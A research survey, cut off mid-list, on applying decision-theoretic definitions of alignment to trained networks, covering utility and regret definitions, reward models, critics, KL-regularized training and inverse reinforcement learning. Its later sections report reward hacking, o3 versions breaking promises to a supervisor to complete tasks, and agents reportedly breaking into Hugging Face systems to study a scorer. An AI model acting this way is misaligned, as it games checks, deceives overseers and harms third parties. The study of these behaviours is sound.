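# Obstacles to applying decision-theoretic definitions of alignment to trained neural networks

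## What decision-theoretic definitions of alignment require of an agent

AI alignment research aims to get AI systems to do what the people they serve want. Some of its most exact definitions of alignment come from decision theory, the study of how an agent with given beliefs and values should choose. Under these definitions, a system is aligned when its utility function (an assignment of numbers to outcomes), or its behavior given its beliefs, stands in the right relation to the wishes of its principal, the person or group it serves. Such definitions fit an agent whose designers wrote its goals down. Most prominent AI systems today, however, are neural networks, which engineers train on data instead of programming line by line. Training does not produce an explicit utility function or list of beliefs, and it does not guarantee that the network's choices are consistent. Applying the definitions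 to a network requires knowing what conditions it must meet and how to test whether it meets them.

### The expected-utility model

Decision theorists describe an agent by a belief P, which gives a probability to each state the world might be in, and a utility function U, which gives a number to each outcome. The rule that joins them, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, is to "choose the act with the highest expected utility". The expected utility of an action a is

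EU(a) = Σ P(s) × U(a, s), summed over the states s,

where U(a, s) is the utility of the outcome that a brings about in state s.

An assistant might have to book a flight for a user with a meeting in Oslo on Friday. A direct flight is expensive and arrives on time. A cheaper ticket has a tight connection in Frankfurt, and if the user misses the connection, she misses the meeting. Arriving on time has a utility of 1 with the cheaper ticket and 0.75 with the direct flight, and missing the meeting has a utility of 0. If the assistant gives the connection a 10 per cent chance of failing, the cheaper ticket has an expected utility of 0.9, so the assistant books it. At 40 per cent, the cheaper ticket's expected utility is only 0.6, so it books the direct flight.

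In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when the numbers in a utility function are not arbitrary. They started from an agent's preferences between lotteries, which are options that yield outcomes with known probabilities, and imposed four conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* sets out as axioms. Completeness requires that, given any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that an agent who likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, also likes C at least as much as A. Continuity requires that if the agent ranks B between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence requires that mixing the same extra prospect, at the same probability, into two options does not change which one the agent prefers.

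An agent whose preferences meet all four conditions always prefers the lottery with the higher expected value of some function U, and any agent that maximizes such an expectation meets all four. U can be found by asking the user about gambles between the best outcome, assigned 1, and the worst, assigned 0. If she would accept a three-in-four chance of the best outcome (with the worst otherwise) as an even swap for the direct flight, the direct flight is worth 0.75. The choice of 1 and 0 is arbitrary, so U is unique only up to a positive affine transformation. Multiplying every value by the same positive constant and then adding another constant to each preserves the preferences, so 5, 4 and 1 serve as well as 1, 0.75 and 0. Other changes can alter preferences between lotteries. If 0.75 becomes 0.95, the three outcomes keep their order, but at a 10 per cent risk the user now prefers the direct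 flight to the cheap ticket.

Consistent preferences can be represented as expected-utility maximization, but this does not mean that the agent stores the utility function U anywhere or computes with it. Whether a network satisfies the completeness axiom also depends on what counts as a preference. If a preference is only a disposition to choose, then, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, completeness holds automatically, because the agent has to choose something. A language model always produces some next word, so on that reading it satisfies the axiom without having compared anything. Most philosophers take preferences to be judgements that explain choices, and it is not obvious whether a network has any such judgements.

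Von Neumann and Morgenstern also took the probabilities as given, but a travel assistant is not given the probability of a missed connection. In 1954, Leonard Savage derived both P and U from preferences, with P unique and U unique up to positive affine transformation. His derivation requires a very rich set of preferences. The agent must rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including ones that nobody could ever choose, such as a ticket that makes the user miss her meeting precisely when every flight runs on time. The value of an outcome also must not depend on the state in which it occurs.

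People break these conditions too. In a case Maurice Allais devised, many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a gamble with a 33 per cent chance of $2,500, a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a 33 per cent chance of $2,500 to a 34 per cent chance of $2,400. The second choice only removes a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 from both options in the first, so the pattern violates independence and no utility function over these prizes fits it. A definition of alignment that takes the principal's utility as an input therefore idealizes the principal as well as the machine.

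### Three ways to define alignment

The simplest definition requires the agent's utility function U to equal cW + d, where W is the principal's utility function, c and d are constants, and c is positive. *ARCANE* (2025), a paper on systems of several cooperating AI models, uses a looser definition. It calls a system functionally aligned if its proxy utility ranks outcomes in the same order as the stakeholder's true utility. That is enough when the system chooses among finished outputs whose value is settled, but the change from 0.75 to 0.95 shows that two agents can agree on the order and still disagree about a gamble. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) expresses values as a reward function, which assigns a number to each state. A policy maps what a system has observed to probabilities over its next actions, and the paper counts a rational robot as aligned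 if every policy that is optimal for its reward function is also optimal for the human's. Infinitely many reward functions share any given optimal policy, so a robot and a human can assign different rewards and still always agree on what to do.

An agent that copies a person's utility function can end up wanting the wrong thing. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that adopts a person's desire for coffee and so wants coffee itself, when the person wants it to help her get some. The paper instead makes the person's utility, W, the fixed target of the robot's choices. On this assistance definition, the agent picks the action that maximizes Σ P(s) × W(a, s) under its own beliefs P. In the paper's model, these beliefs include beliefs about W, since only the human knows W at the start. Informally, the agent tries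 to do what its principal wants but may fail through ignorance.

Regret definitions leave the agent's beliefs and utilities out of it. For Brown and colleagues a policy π is ε-value aligned if, in every state s,

V(best, s) − V(π, s) ≤ ε,

where V(π, s) is the reward, by the human's standard, that π can expect to collect from s onwards, and V(best, s) is the most that any policy could expect. Because V is an expectation, one unlucky connection does not make the assistant misaligned. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) makes a similar demand, that assessors fix the target in advance and not reconstruct it from how things turned out.

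| Definition | Condition | Input from the principal | Input from the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility match | U = cW + d, with c > 0 | W | U |
| Assistance | the chosen action maximizes expected W under the agent's beliefs | W | P, including beliefs about W, and the rule by which it chooses |
| Regret | V(best, s) − V(π, s) ≤ ε in every state s | W and a model of the environment | its policy in every state |

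An assistant making a single booking can be aligned under some of these definitions but not others. Suppose the Frankfurt connection really fails 10 per cent of the time, but the assistant uses an old timetable and puts the risk at 40 per cent. It has the same utilities as the user and books the direct flight. It is aligned by the utility-match and assistance definitions, but its choice lowers the user's expected utility by 0.9 − 0.75 = 0.15, so it fails any regret threshold below 0.15. A second assistant has the correct timetable but assigns the direct flight a utility of 0.95, perhaps because its training favoured expensive tickets. It books the same flight with the same regret, but its utilities and reasons differ from the user's.

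Regret seems to suit neural networks because a network does have a policy, but the bound must hold in every state, and no tester can try every text that a language model might receive. Brown and colleagues wanted a test that, like a driving test, needs only a handful of questions. They found exact verification impossible in settings where the tester can only ask the robot for actions. Their provable tests assume that the robot acts rationally on some reward function, which lets the tester infer its behaviour in new situations from a few answers. These tests therefore again require the agent to have a utility function.

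Delegating decisions broadly requires even more of an agent. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) model principal and agent as expected-utility maximizers. They prove that the principal should delegate every decision in a suitably rich class only if, on learning the agent's beliefs and utilities, she would come to share its ranking of the available actions. She can tolerate more disagreement when delegating a narrow class of decisions. They acknowledge that the assumption of expected-utility maximization "rarely holds in practice", particularly for neural networks, whose preferences may be intransitive or vary with context. They defend the assumption as a benchmark, which seems reasonable. They also argue that it gives a lower bound on the difficulty of delegation, because if broad delegation is hard with transparent, rational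 agents, it can only be harder with opaque ones. This second defence assumes that an opaque network has an objective that outsiders cannot see, but it is doubtful whether the network has one at all.

### What a trained network supplies

After training, engineers have a set of weights (the numbers that determine how the network turns inputs into outputs), the policy those weights implement, and a record of the training process. For a language model, the policy maps the text so far to probabilities for the next token, which is a word or part of a word. A travel assistant built on such a model books a flight by producing tokens that other software turns into a booking.

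Training usually runs in stages. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the network gets better at predicting the next token in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues with a smaller set of chosen examples, such as conversations in which an assistant answers well. In reinforcement learning, the network produces replies or actions, a scoring procedure gives each a numerical reward, and the algorithm changes the weights to make high-reward behaviour more likely. In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Anca Dragan recalls that researchers once pretended they could write down a perfect reward function, and have since moved to learning one from human feedback.

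The training process applies criteria such as accurate prediction or reward to a language model, but this does not make either one the model's utility function. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) point out in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that once training is over, the system's outputs no longer depend on the criterion that selected it. When an assistant based on such a model books a flight, its weights are fixed and no reward needs to be computed.

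*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) argues that conceptions of alignment often differ on what should be aligned, as well as on what properties it should have. One conception in the paper calls an AI aligned if it does what we want. That definition can be applied directly to a policy, but to apply a definition in terms of utilities, someone must first locate the utilities.

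### Behavioural objectives and mesa-objectives

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A system can produce good results without being an optimizer, as a bottle cap does when it keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything. When training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, they call the network a mesa-optimizer and the objective used in its search the mesa-objective. The mesa-objective can differ from the base objective, which is the criterion used to train the network. In their toy example, an agent is trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things score equally well in these mazes, and only a maze with blue doors and other red objects can distinguish them.

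A system's behavioural objective is the objective its behaviour appears to optimize. More formally, it is what perfect inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) would recover. IRL infers a reward function from observed behaviour, given an assumption about how the agent turns goals into actions.

A trained network has a mesa-objective only if it performs internal search, and Hubinger and colleagues state that it need not do so. Their concrete examples in 2019 were systems with planning or optimization built in, and research in which recurrent networks learned optimization algorithms. They also assume that systems that perform search have coherent objectives. In a footnote, they call this assumption reasonable but leave it unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherence.

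The behavioural objective has the opposite weakness, since arguably everything has one. A bottle cap's behavioural objective is the function that assigns 1 to whatever the cap does and 0 to anything else. Any policy is optimal for some function like this. To get a more informative objective, an analyst has to distinguish the actions that express the goal from those that were mistakes. *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, a later post that refines this vocabulary, relies on that distinction. It calls an agent intent aligned if the optimal policy for its behavioural objective would take no actions that humans would judge bad or dangerous, and it describes the optimal policy as what the agent would do if it never made mistakes. A reviewer of the post objected that nobody has made clear what perfect IRL is. The reviewer imagined a well-meaning AI researcher who unwittingly builds a dangerous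 system. Under the post's definitions, the disaster must come from a lack of capability, but the reviewer could not see in what sense the researcher lacked capability.

### Three gaps between the model and the network

If the travel assistant is a trained language model, an engineer who inspects its weights finds no entry that assigns 0 to a missed meeting and 0.75 to a direct flight. The network has no explicit utility function, so the utility-match definition has nothing to compare with W. Researchers can estimate a utility function U from the assistant's choices, or search its internals for a quantity that plays the same role. Either result is a hypothesis about the network and may be false.

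The assistant's choices may also be inconsistent across contexts. Suppose it can also book a third option, a flight on Thursday evening with a night in a hotel. In requests that emphasize price, it picks the Frankfurt ticket over the direct flight. In requests that emphasize time away from home, it picks the direct flight over the Thursday one, and in requests that emphasize the meeting, it picks Thursday over Frankfurt. No utility function over the three flights can represent this cycle, whether or not rational agents must avoid such cycles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a parallel case with cars and gives John Broome's reply that if the context changes the option, the option's description should include the context, and if it doesn't, transitivity should hold. Treating "the direct flight, in a request about price" as a separate outcome removes the cycle. But if we do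 this for every request, U becomes a record of past bookings that predicts nothing about the next one, much like the bottle cap's objective. Herrmann and colleagues raise the possibility that real models choose in cycles but don't test it, and how often this happens is an empirical question.

Even a perfectly consistent assistant may not divide cleanly into beliefs and goals. An assistant that always books the direct flight might put the risk of missing the connection in Frankfurt at 40 per cent and share the user's utilities, or put it at 10 per cent and overvalue direct flights. Savage's agent would have further preferences that settle the question, for instance about a small bet on whether the connection will hold. The network may have no comparable preferences. Training could have left it with a single association between short layovers and not booking, which functions as both a belief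 and a goal without being either. Asking it for the odds produces more text from the same policy, and that text need not report the probability that drives the bookings. If there is no such probability, it makes no sense to ask whether the assistant misjudged the timetable or has the wrong priorities. The assistance definition counts only wrong priorities as misalignment, so it can't classify this assistant.

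## Reward models, critics and value heads as candidate utility functions

A language model may have no utility function written in its weights, but reinforcement learning uses other components that output numbers. A reward model scores the model's replies, and a critic predicts those scores. Each is a candidate for the utility function U because it takes in a situation and returns a number. But it can serve as U in a definition of alignment only if that number rates outcomes and the agent's own choices maximize its expected value.

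### One step of reinforcement learning

Suppose engineers are training the travel assistant, and a user asks for a flight to Oslo. The policy writes a reply token by token. A reward model, which is a separate network trained to predict which replies people prefer, gives the finished reply a reward of 0.8. (For tasks with checkable answers, such as programming, an automatic test can supply the reward instead.) A critic has predicted a reward of 0.6 from the request alone. The actual reward is 0.2 higher than the prediction, so the algorithm changes the policy's weights to make that reply more likely. If the critic had predicted 0.9, the algorithm would have made the same reply less likely, even though its reward was still 0.8.

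Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *LE CRITIQUE*, give the general form of this step. Leaving out some stabilizing factors, the weights move in proportion to

A × ∇ log π(y | x), with A = R − V(x),

where x is the request, y is the reply, R is its reward and V(x) is the critic's prediction. The gradient ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in which the weights must move to raise the probability of y fastest. A, the advantage, determines how far they move and whether they go forwards or backwards. A critic can also make a fresh prediction after every token, which gives each token its own advantage.

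The reward affects the policy only through this multiplier. The step does not give the policy R as an input, so the policy could go through millions of updates without containing anything that represents reward.

Of the components in this step, the reward model comes closest to rating outcomes, but the trainers use its scores to estimate W, the principal's utility, and the assistant runs without them after training. The scores may also be unreliable estimates of W. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy) argues that reward functions often mix the things people want for their own sake with the things they want only as means, because people's beliefs about how to reach their goals distort the rewards. For example, a rater who thinks that tight connections usually fail will prefer replies that recommend direct flights. A reward model trained on her ratings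 then gives direct flights a high score, even though she only wanted to get to her meeting. If she is wrong about connections, a policy that maximized this reward perfectly would still waste her money on direct flights.

### What a critic estimates

The critic's V(x) is the average reward of the replies that the current policy would write to x. Early in training, the assistant might find an acceptable flight for 30 per cent of difficult requests, earning a reward of 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. An accurate critic gives those requests a value of 0.3. Later the assistant succeeds 80 per cent of the time, and an accurate critic gives the same requests a value of 0.8. The reward for an acceptable flight is still 1, and the critic's value has risen because the policy has improved.

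In the basic version of the algorithm, the critic's prediction doesn't affect the direction in which training pushes the policy on average. Its contribution to the average update is proportional to

V(x) × Σ π(y | x) ∇ log π(y | x) = V(x) × ∇ Σ π(y | x) = 0,

summed over all possible replies y, because their probabilities always add up to 1. Engineers could swap a good critic for one that returns an arbitrary number for each request, and the expected update would stay the same. Individual updates would be noisier, which is why a good critic is useful. (Some versions train the policy partly on the critic's later predictions instead of the final reward, and there a bad critic does bias the result.) It is hard to see how the critic could hold the agent's goals if replacing it with an arbitrary one leaves the training objective untouched.

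Proximal policy optimization (PPO) was long the standard algorithm for training language models on human feedback. Its critic is typically a copy of the language model with a value head, an output layer that returns a single number. Engineers usually discard the critic when they deploy the policy. Much of the field has since moved to group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which trains no critic. Instead, the policy writes several replies to the same request, and the algorithm subtracts their average reward from the reward of each. If four replies receive rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.5, and the algorithm makes the first two replies more likely and the others less likely. This average replaces the critic's estimate, but it is not a plausible candidate for a utility function.

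Critics have had a revival in 2026. Venkatraman and colleagues give theirs information that the policy cannot see. In one experiment, a small language model fills in a Sudoku grid one cell at a time while the critic reads the complete solution. Training with these better-informed critics worked better than training with an ordinary critic or a GRPO-style average on every task they tried, and the gain over the ordinary critic was largest in Sudoku. Because the Sudoku critic sees the solution and the policy does not, the critic's evaluations cannot simply be the policy's own.

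In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) replace the separate critic with a probe, a linear regression that predicts expected reward from the policy's internal activations and its uncertainty about the tokens it wrote. They retrain the probe throughout the run to keep up with changes in the policy. On mathematics, coding and other tasks, the probe was competitive with a separately trained critic as large as the policy, and often more accurate.

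This is better evidence than a separate critic could provide, because the information is inside the network that acts. But the rewards in these experiments are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the expected reward is the probability that the policy will answer correctly. That looks more like a belief about its own ability than a utility. A student can know she will fail an exam whether or not she cares about passing. A successful probe also doesn't show that the policy uses the information to choose its words.

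### What a policy trained on reward would maximize

Even a perfectly trained policy need not be a reward maximizer. Trainers often add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. For a single prompt, with r(y) as the reward for reply y, the training objective becomes

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π_ref(y)].

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies. It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise, and β sets the price of moving away. To find the best policy, define

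π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log[π*(y) / π_ref(y)] + β log Z. Putting this into J cancels the reference policy and leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π*(y)].

The first term does not depend on π. The second is −β times the KL divergence between π and π*, and that divergence is smallest when π = π*. The optimum is therefore π*, which is obtained by multiplying each reply's old probability by exp(r(y)/β) and rescaling the results to sum to 1.

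Suppose there are two possible replies, with rewards of 1 and 0, and the reference policy gives them with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9. If β is 0.5, the better reply's weight is 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.74 and the other's stays at 0.9. The optimal policy therefore gives the better reply with probability 0.74/1.64, or about 45 per cent.

| Policy | Chance of the better reply | Expected reward | Penalty | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
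| Reference | 10% | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Optimal | 45% | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Always the better reply | 100% | 1.00 | 1.15 | −0.15 |
| Always the worse reply | 0% | 0 | 0.05 | −0.05 |

An agent whose utility was r would always give the better reply, but under this objective that is worse than not training the model.

The optimal policy's choice frequencies reflect the reference policy as well as the reward. An observer who saw it choose the worse reply 55 per cent of the time would therefore be wrong to conclude that it valued that reply slightly more, or that it made a lot of mistakes, since this behaviour maximises the objective.

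Treating the whole of J as the agent's utility does not solve the problem, because J does not behave like an expected utility. J is higher for a random mixture of the two replies than for either reply alone, which the independence axiom rules out. Doubling the rewards also raises the chance of the better reply from 45 to 86 per cent, whereas doubling a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function changes no choices. J assigns values to distributions over replies, not a fixed number to each outcome. Training may also stop well short of the optimum, in which case even this description is only approximate.

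### Reward as a target and reward as a cause

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that reward is the wrong kind of thing to be a utility function, because its role is to make certain actions more likely in certain situations, not to rate outcomes. He also expects reinforcement learning not to produce agents that mainly value reward, meaning agents that reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. A later note limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which adjust a policy directly without a model of the environment.

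One of his examples is a robot that puts rubbish in a bin while a person presses a button to deliver reward. When the robot succeeds, its network is presumably processing information about rubbish and bins, so the reward strengthens routines for spotting and moving rubbish. If the robot later works out what the button does, it still has no particular motive to press it, because training has never strengthened decisions made for the sake of reward. It may even have a motive not to press it, because doing so would train it to press again, and a robot that cares about tidying would foresee that it would then tidy less.

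Turner argues that selecting for agents that get a lot of reward need not produce agents that pursue reward, since evolution selected for reproductive fitness and did not produce creatures that pursue fitness as such. Selection for reward also selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. Training in the mazes with red doors, for example, favours seeking red things just as much as seeking doors.

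An experiment from 2022 shows the same ambiguity in practice. Researchers trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game, and rewarded it for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites this as a famous case of right outputs for wrong reasons. Researchers call it goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent stays competent in new situations but pursues something other than what the trainers rewarded. Inferring the agent's utility function from its reward function would have given the wrong answer. The experiment doesn't establish that the agent had a utility function that favoured running right, since a habit of running right would produce the same behaviour.

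Turner's case against identifying reward with utility seems strong to me, but his prediction about what agents will value is less secure. It assumes that early in training an agent has no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. That is plausible for a robot trained from scratch, but a language model has read a great deal about rewards, graders and tests before reinforcement learning begins. Turner noted in 2022 that he had not yet analysed how pretraining would affect his argument.

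### What reward hacking shows about goals

Reward hacking means getting a high score by unintended means, for instance by writing a program that recognizes the test cases and returns the expected answers. Taken alone, it is weak evidence that a model wants reward, although recent models do it often enough that many people interpret it that way. A model might have learned a narrow trick, or might treat passing the tests as the task itself, and neither requires it to care about the number the training process computes.

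Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, designed a more direct test. They reasoned that a model that pursues a grader's approval should change its behaviour when its beliefs about what the grader rewards change. They trained each of two copies of a model on thousands of synthetic documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described an OpenAI grader that rewards completing tasks at all costs and OpenAI leaders who insist on honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The conflict between grader and leaders matters because a model told only about the grader might infer that users or leaders want the same thing.

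Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish the task only by using it. The researchers applied the test to intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
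|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

The late version's 9 per cent comes close to meeting Turner's definition. When the documents described a grader that rewards honesty, this version mostly kept its promise at the cost of the task, even though the leaders in those documents wanted the task done. The researchers suspect that the documents also made honesty more salient in general, because both early copies broke the promise less often than the early version had before reading any documents. A general effect would not explain why the gap between the copies grew so much.

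Tests with neutral choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code, support the same conclusion. During training, the models' choices moved towards the grader's preference when it conflicted with another authority's, and changed relatively little when the conflict did not involve the grader. The trend was clear on some coding tasks and mixed on others. The researchers also tested the method on three models, one trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leaders. It mostly identified which was which, but did poorly on the user-pleasing model in three of four settings.

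These results count against the expectation that concern for reward will stay secondary, at least in heavily trained models that have had no safety training, but they do not supply a utility function. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking relative to a particular range of tasks, so a model might show it in coding but not in conversation. Their definition also covers both a model that pursues approval for its own sake and one that pursues it to protect some other goal. Those two models would have different utility functions and might behave very differently once nobody was grading them.

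The same difficulty arose outside the laboratory in July 2026, when OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the attack seemed motivated mainly by understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, more than by stealing the answers. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had access to many of the agents' reasoning transcripts, so it did not have to infer their motives from actions alone. The finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that the agents cared only about solving the assigned problems. Still, an agent might study a scorer because it values the score or because a passing score is its working definition of success. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training.

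Hacking may also depend on a model's temporary internal state. *Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey et al., 2026) used everyday stories containing no cheating to find a direction in models' activations that tracks how badly a task is going. On impossible or difficult coding tasks, activity along this direction rose over the turns before a model cheated. Subtracting a moderate amount of the direction from Qwen3.6-27B's activations made it cheat less. In GPT-OSS-20B the link was weaker, and activity along the direction did not distinguish runs that ended in cheating from runs that ended in honest failure.

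I don't think this settles whether the agent has a standing goal of getting reward, though it could be evidence that the agent only reacts to failure. An agent that always wanted a passing score but had some aversion to cheating would also cheat only once honest success looked unlikely. When the researchers subtracted a larger amount, the agent began to interpret failing tests as passing. That suggests the direction carries information about progress, which is part of the agent's beliefs, and changing an agent's beliefs can change its actions without changing its goals.

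### Systems that consult a value function when they act

The question post *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer gwern argued, against Turner, that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. This argument has most force for systems that use a value function to choose their actions. The best-known cases are AlphaGo and AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing programs. As Venkatraman and colleagues recount, both used a value network alongside a policy network to guide a tree search. The policy network suggests promising moves, the search explores the positions they lead to, and the value network estimates how the game will end from there. The program then plays a move that the search favours. Altering the value network would therefore change how the program plays, whereas altering a critic that had been discarded after training would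 have no effect.

It is reasonable to say that a game-playing system pursues what its value function measures. Strictly, though, the value function corresponds to expected utility (EU), not utility (U). The programmers specified the utilities of finished games, say 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. For an unfinished game, the value network's output combines those utilities with an estimate of how likely each result is. If the network rates a lost position highly, the error is in its estimate of the chances, not in its utilities. We can tell the two apart only because the rules of the game determine who has won.

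Engineers can build a similar system with value-guided decoding, in which a language model proposes several continuations and a value function picks the best. The value function then helps determine the output, but it can choose only from what the language model proposes. If the language model writes the better of two replies 10 per cent of the time and the value function always scores that reply higher, the system gives the better reply about 34 per cent of the time with four drafts and about 81 per cent with sixteen. With few drafts, an observer who inferred the system's utilities from its replies alone would again underestimate how much the value function favours the better reply.

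## Why behaviour does not separate beliefs from goals

Very different utility functions can produce exactly the same choices when combined with different beliefs. So if the components used in training do not supply the assistant's utility function, we may not be able to infer it from its choices alone.

### A utility function for every policy

Take any policy π that picks a single action in each situation. Call everything the agent ever observes and does its history, and define

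U(h) = 1 if every action in history h is the one π would take, and U(h) = 0 otherwise.

Following π guarantees a utility of 1, so π maximizes expected U whatever the agent believes about the world. The bottle cap's objective was a simple case of this. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used the construction in 2018 to argue that maximizing expected utility does not by itself amount to pursuing a goal. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* similarly argues that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherent preferences, because some utility function ranks that history above every other.

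The construction is even less informative for a language model, which samples its words and gives practically every text a small but nonzero probability. A sampled policy maximizes expected U only if every history it might produce has the highest possible value. U must therefore give practically every text the same value, in which case every other policy maximizes it too.

The utility-match definition is therefore useless unless something restricts U. Suppose an assistant always makes the best booking for its user. The constructed U gives 1 to whatever the assistant books and 0 to everything else, while the user's utility function W distinguishes a cheap, punctual trip from an expensive one. U and W don't match, so the ideal assistant counts as misaligned. But W fits the same bookings, and an analyst who chose W as the assistant's utility function would call it aligned. The analyst could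 restrict U's domain, for instance to price and arrival time. An assistant whose choices cycle with the wording of the request would then have no utility function, so the claim that it has one could turn out false. The analyst could also require U to be much shorter to write down than the policy, but neither restriction comes from the assistant's behaviour.

### Three explanations of one booking

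Even with a sensible domain, a choice can have several explanations. Suppose a safe flight is worth $60 to the user, and a risky one is worth $100 if it arrives on time and nothing if it is late. The assistant books the safe flight.

| Explanation | Believed chance of arriving on time | Utility of $0, $60 and $100 | Expected utility, safe | Expected utility, risky | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
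| Pessimism | 0.5 | 0, 60, 100 | 60 | 50 | picks the better option |
| Caution | 0.7 | 0, 0.8, 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | picks the better option |
| Error | 0.7 | 0, 60, 100 | 60 | 70 | picks the worse option |

The planner is the procedure that turns beliefs and goals into actions. If the risky flight really has a 0.7 chance of arriving on time and the user values money linearly, all three assistants cost her an expected $10. A better timetable would correct only the pessimistic assistant's choice. As with the Oslo bookings, the pessimistic assistant satisfies the assistance definition and the cautious one does not. The erring assistant has the right beliefs and utilities, but its planner fails to act on them.

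Watching more bookings may not distinguish the two assistants. If the value of the safe flight varies, the pessimist switches to the risky flight once the safe one is worth less than $50. The cautious assistant switches once the safe flight's utility falls below 0.7. If its utility function assigns $50 a utility of exactly 0.7, both assistants switch at the same point and make the same choices however much the safe flight is worth.

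A side bet of the kind that Savage's derivation relies on can distinguish the pessimist from the cautious assistant. When offered a choice between $100 if the risky flight is on time and $100 if it is late, the pessimist is indifferent, while the cautious assistant prefers to bet that the flight will be on time. But an observer can still defend the third explanation by supposing that the planner chooses correctly between bets and errs only when it compares a safe flight with a risky one.

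Alignment might be definable without separating beliefs from utilities. The post *Policy Alignment* proposes that a robot take the action the human would like it to take in its current state of knowledge, as judged by the human's beliefs and utilities together. In the decision theory of Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, different pairs of beliefs and utilities can represent the same preferences, and the proposal gives the same answer for every such pair. The robot still needs to learn how the human's beliefs and utilities together rank its actions, and it cannot access this ranking directly. The ranking also depends on any mistaken beliefs the human has about the consequences of those actions.

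### Rewards that fit optimal behaviour

Even if the planner is assumed to be perfect, many reward functions remain possible. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who formally introduced IRL in 2000, assumed that the observed policy was optimal and that the environment was known. A reward function fits such a policy if, in every state, taking a different action first and then following the policy would not increase the expected reward. A reward of zero everywhere always fits. Any positive rescaling of a fitting reward function also fits, but rescaling is harmless here, as it is for utilities.

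Reward shaping creates a less harmless ambiguity. Engineers shape a reward by adding a term to each step from a state s to a state s′:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is the discount applied to later rewards, and Φ is any function of states that is zero wherever the task ends. Over a whole trip the added terms cancel, apart from −Φ(start), which is the same for every policy. R and R′ therefore have the same optimal policies. Suppose R gives 100 for reaching Oslo, there is no discount, and Φ is 30 in Frankfurt and zero elsewhere. R′ then gives 30 for landing in Frankfurt and 70 for flying on to Oslo, and subtracts 30 if the user gets stranded in Frankfurt. We can't tell from bookings alone whether the assistant values landing in Frankfurt.

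Observing an agent in varied environments reduces the ambiguity. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites a result by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh that observing optimal policies under all possible dynamics can determine the reward except for the harmless rescaling. This works only if the observer restricts the form of the reward, for instance by making it depend on states alone, because the shaping terms above cancel under any dynamics and no new environment can reveal them.

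### Unknown planners and the failure of simplicity

Armstrong and Mindermann ask what an observer can infer when the planner is also unknown. They represent a planner as a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy. A pair (p, R) explains an observed policy π if p(R) = π. They assume the observer knows π and the environment perfectly.

Under these conditions, every reward function is compatible with every policy. Given a policy π and any reward function R, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π. This is a serious problem if someone builds a system to maximize the inferred reward. Tom Everitt and colleagues had already proved that, whatever such a system does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the worst possible, and the observations have not ruled that function out.

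One might hope to avoid this by preferring simple explanations, as scientists do when many curves fit the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Any pair that fits can generate π, because a program need only apply the planner to the reward, so no such pair can be much simpler than π itself. But three uninformative pairs come close to this minimum:

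- a planner that always returns π, with a reward of zero for everything
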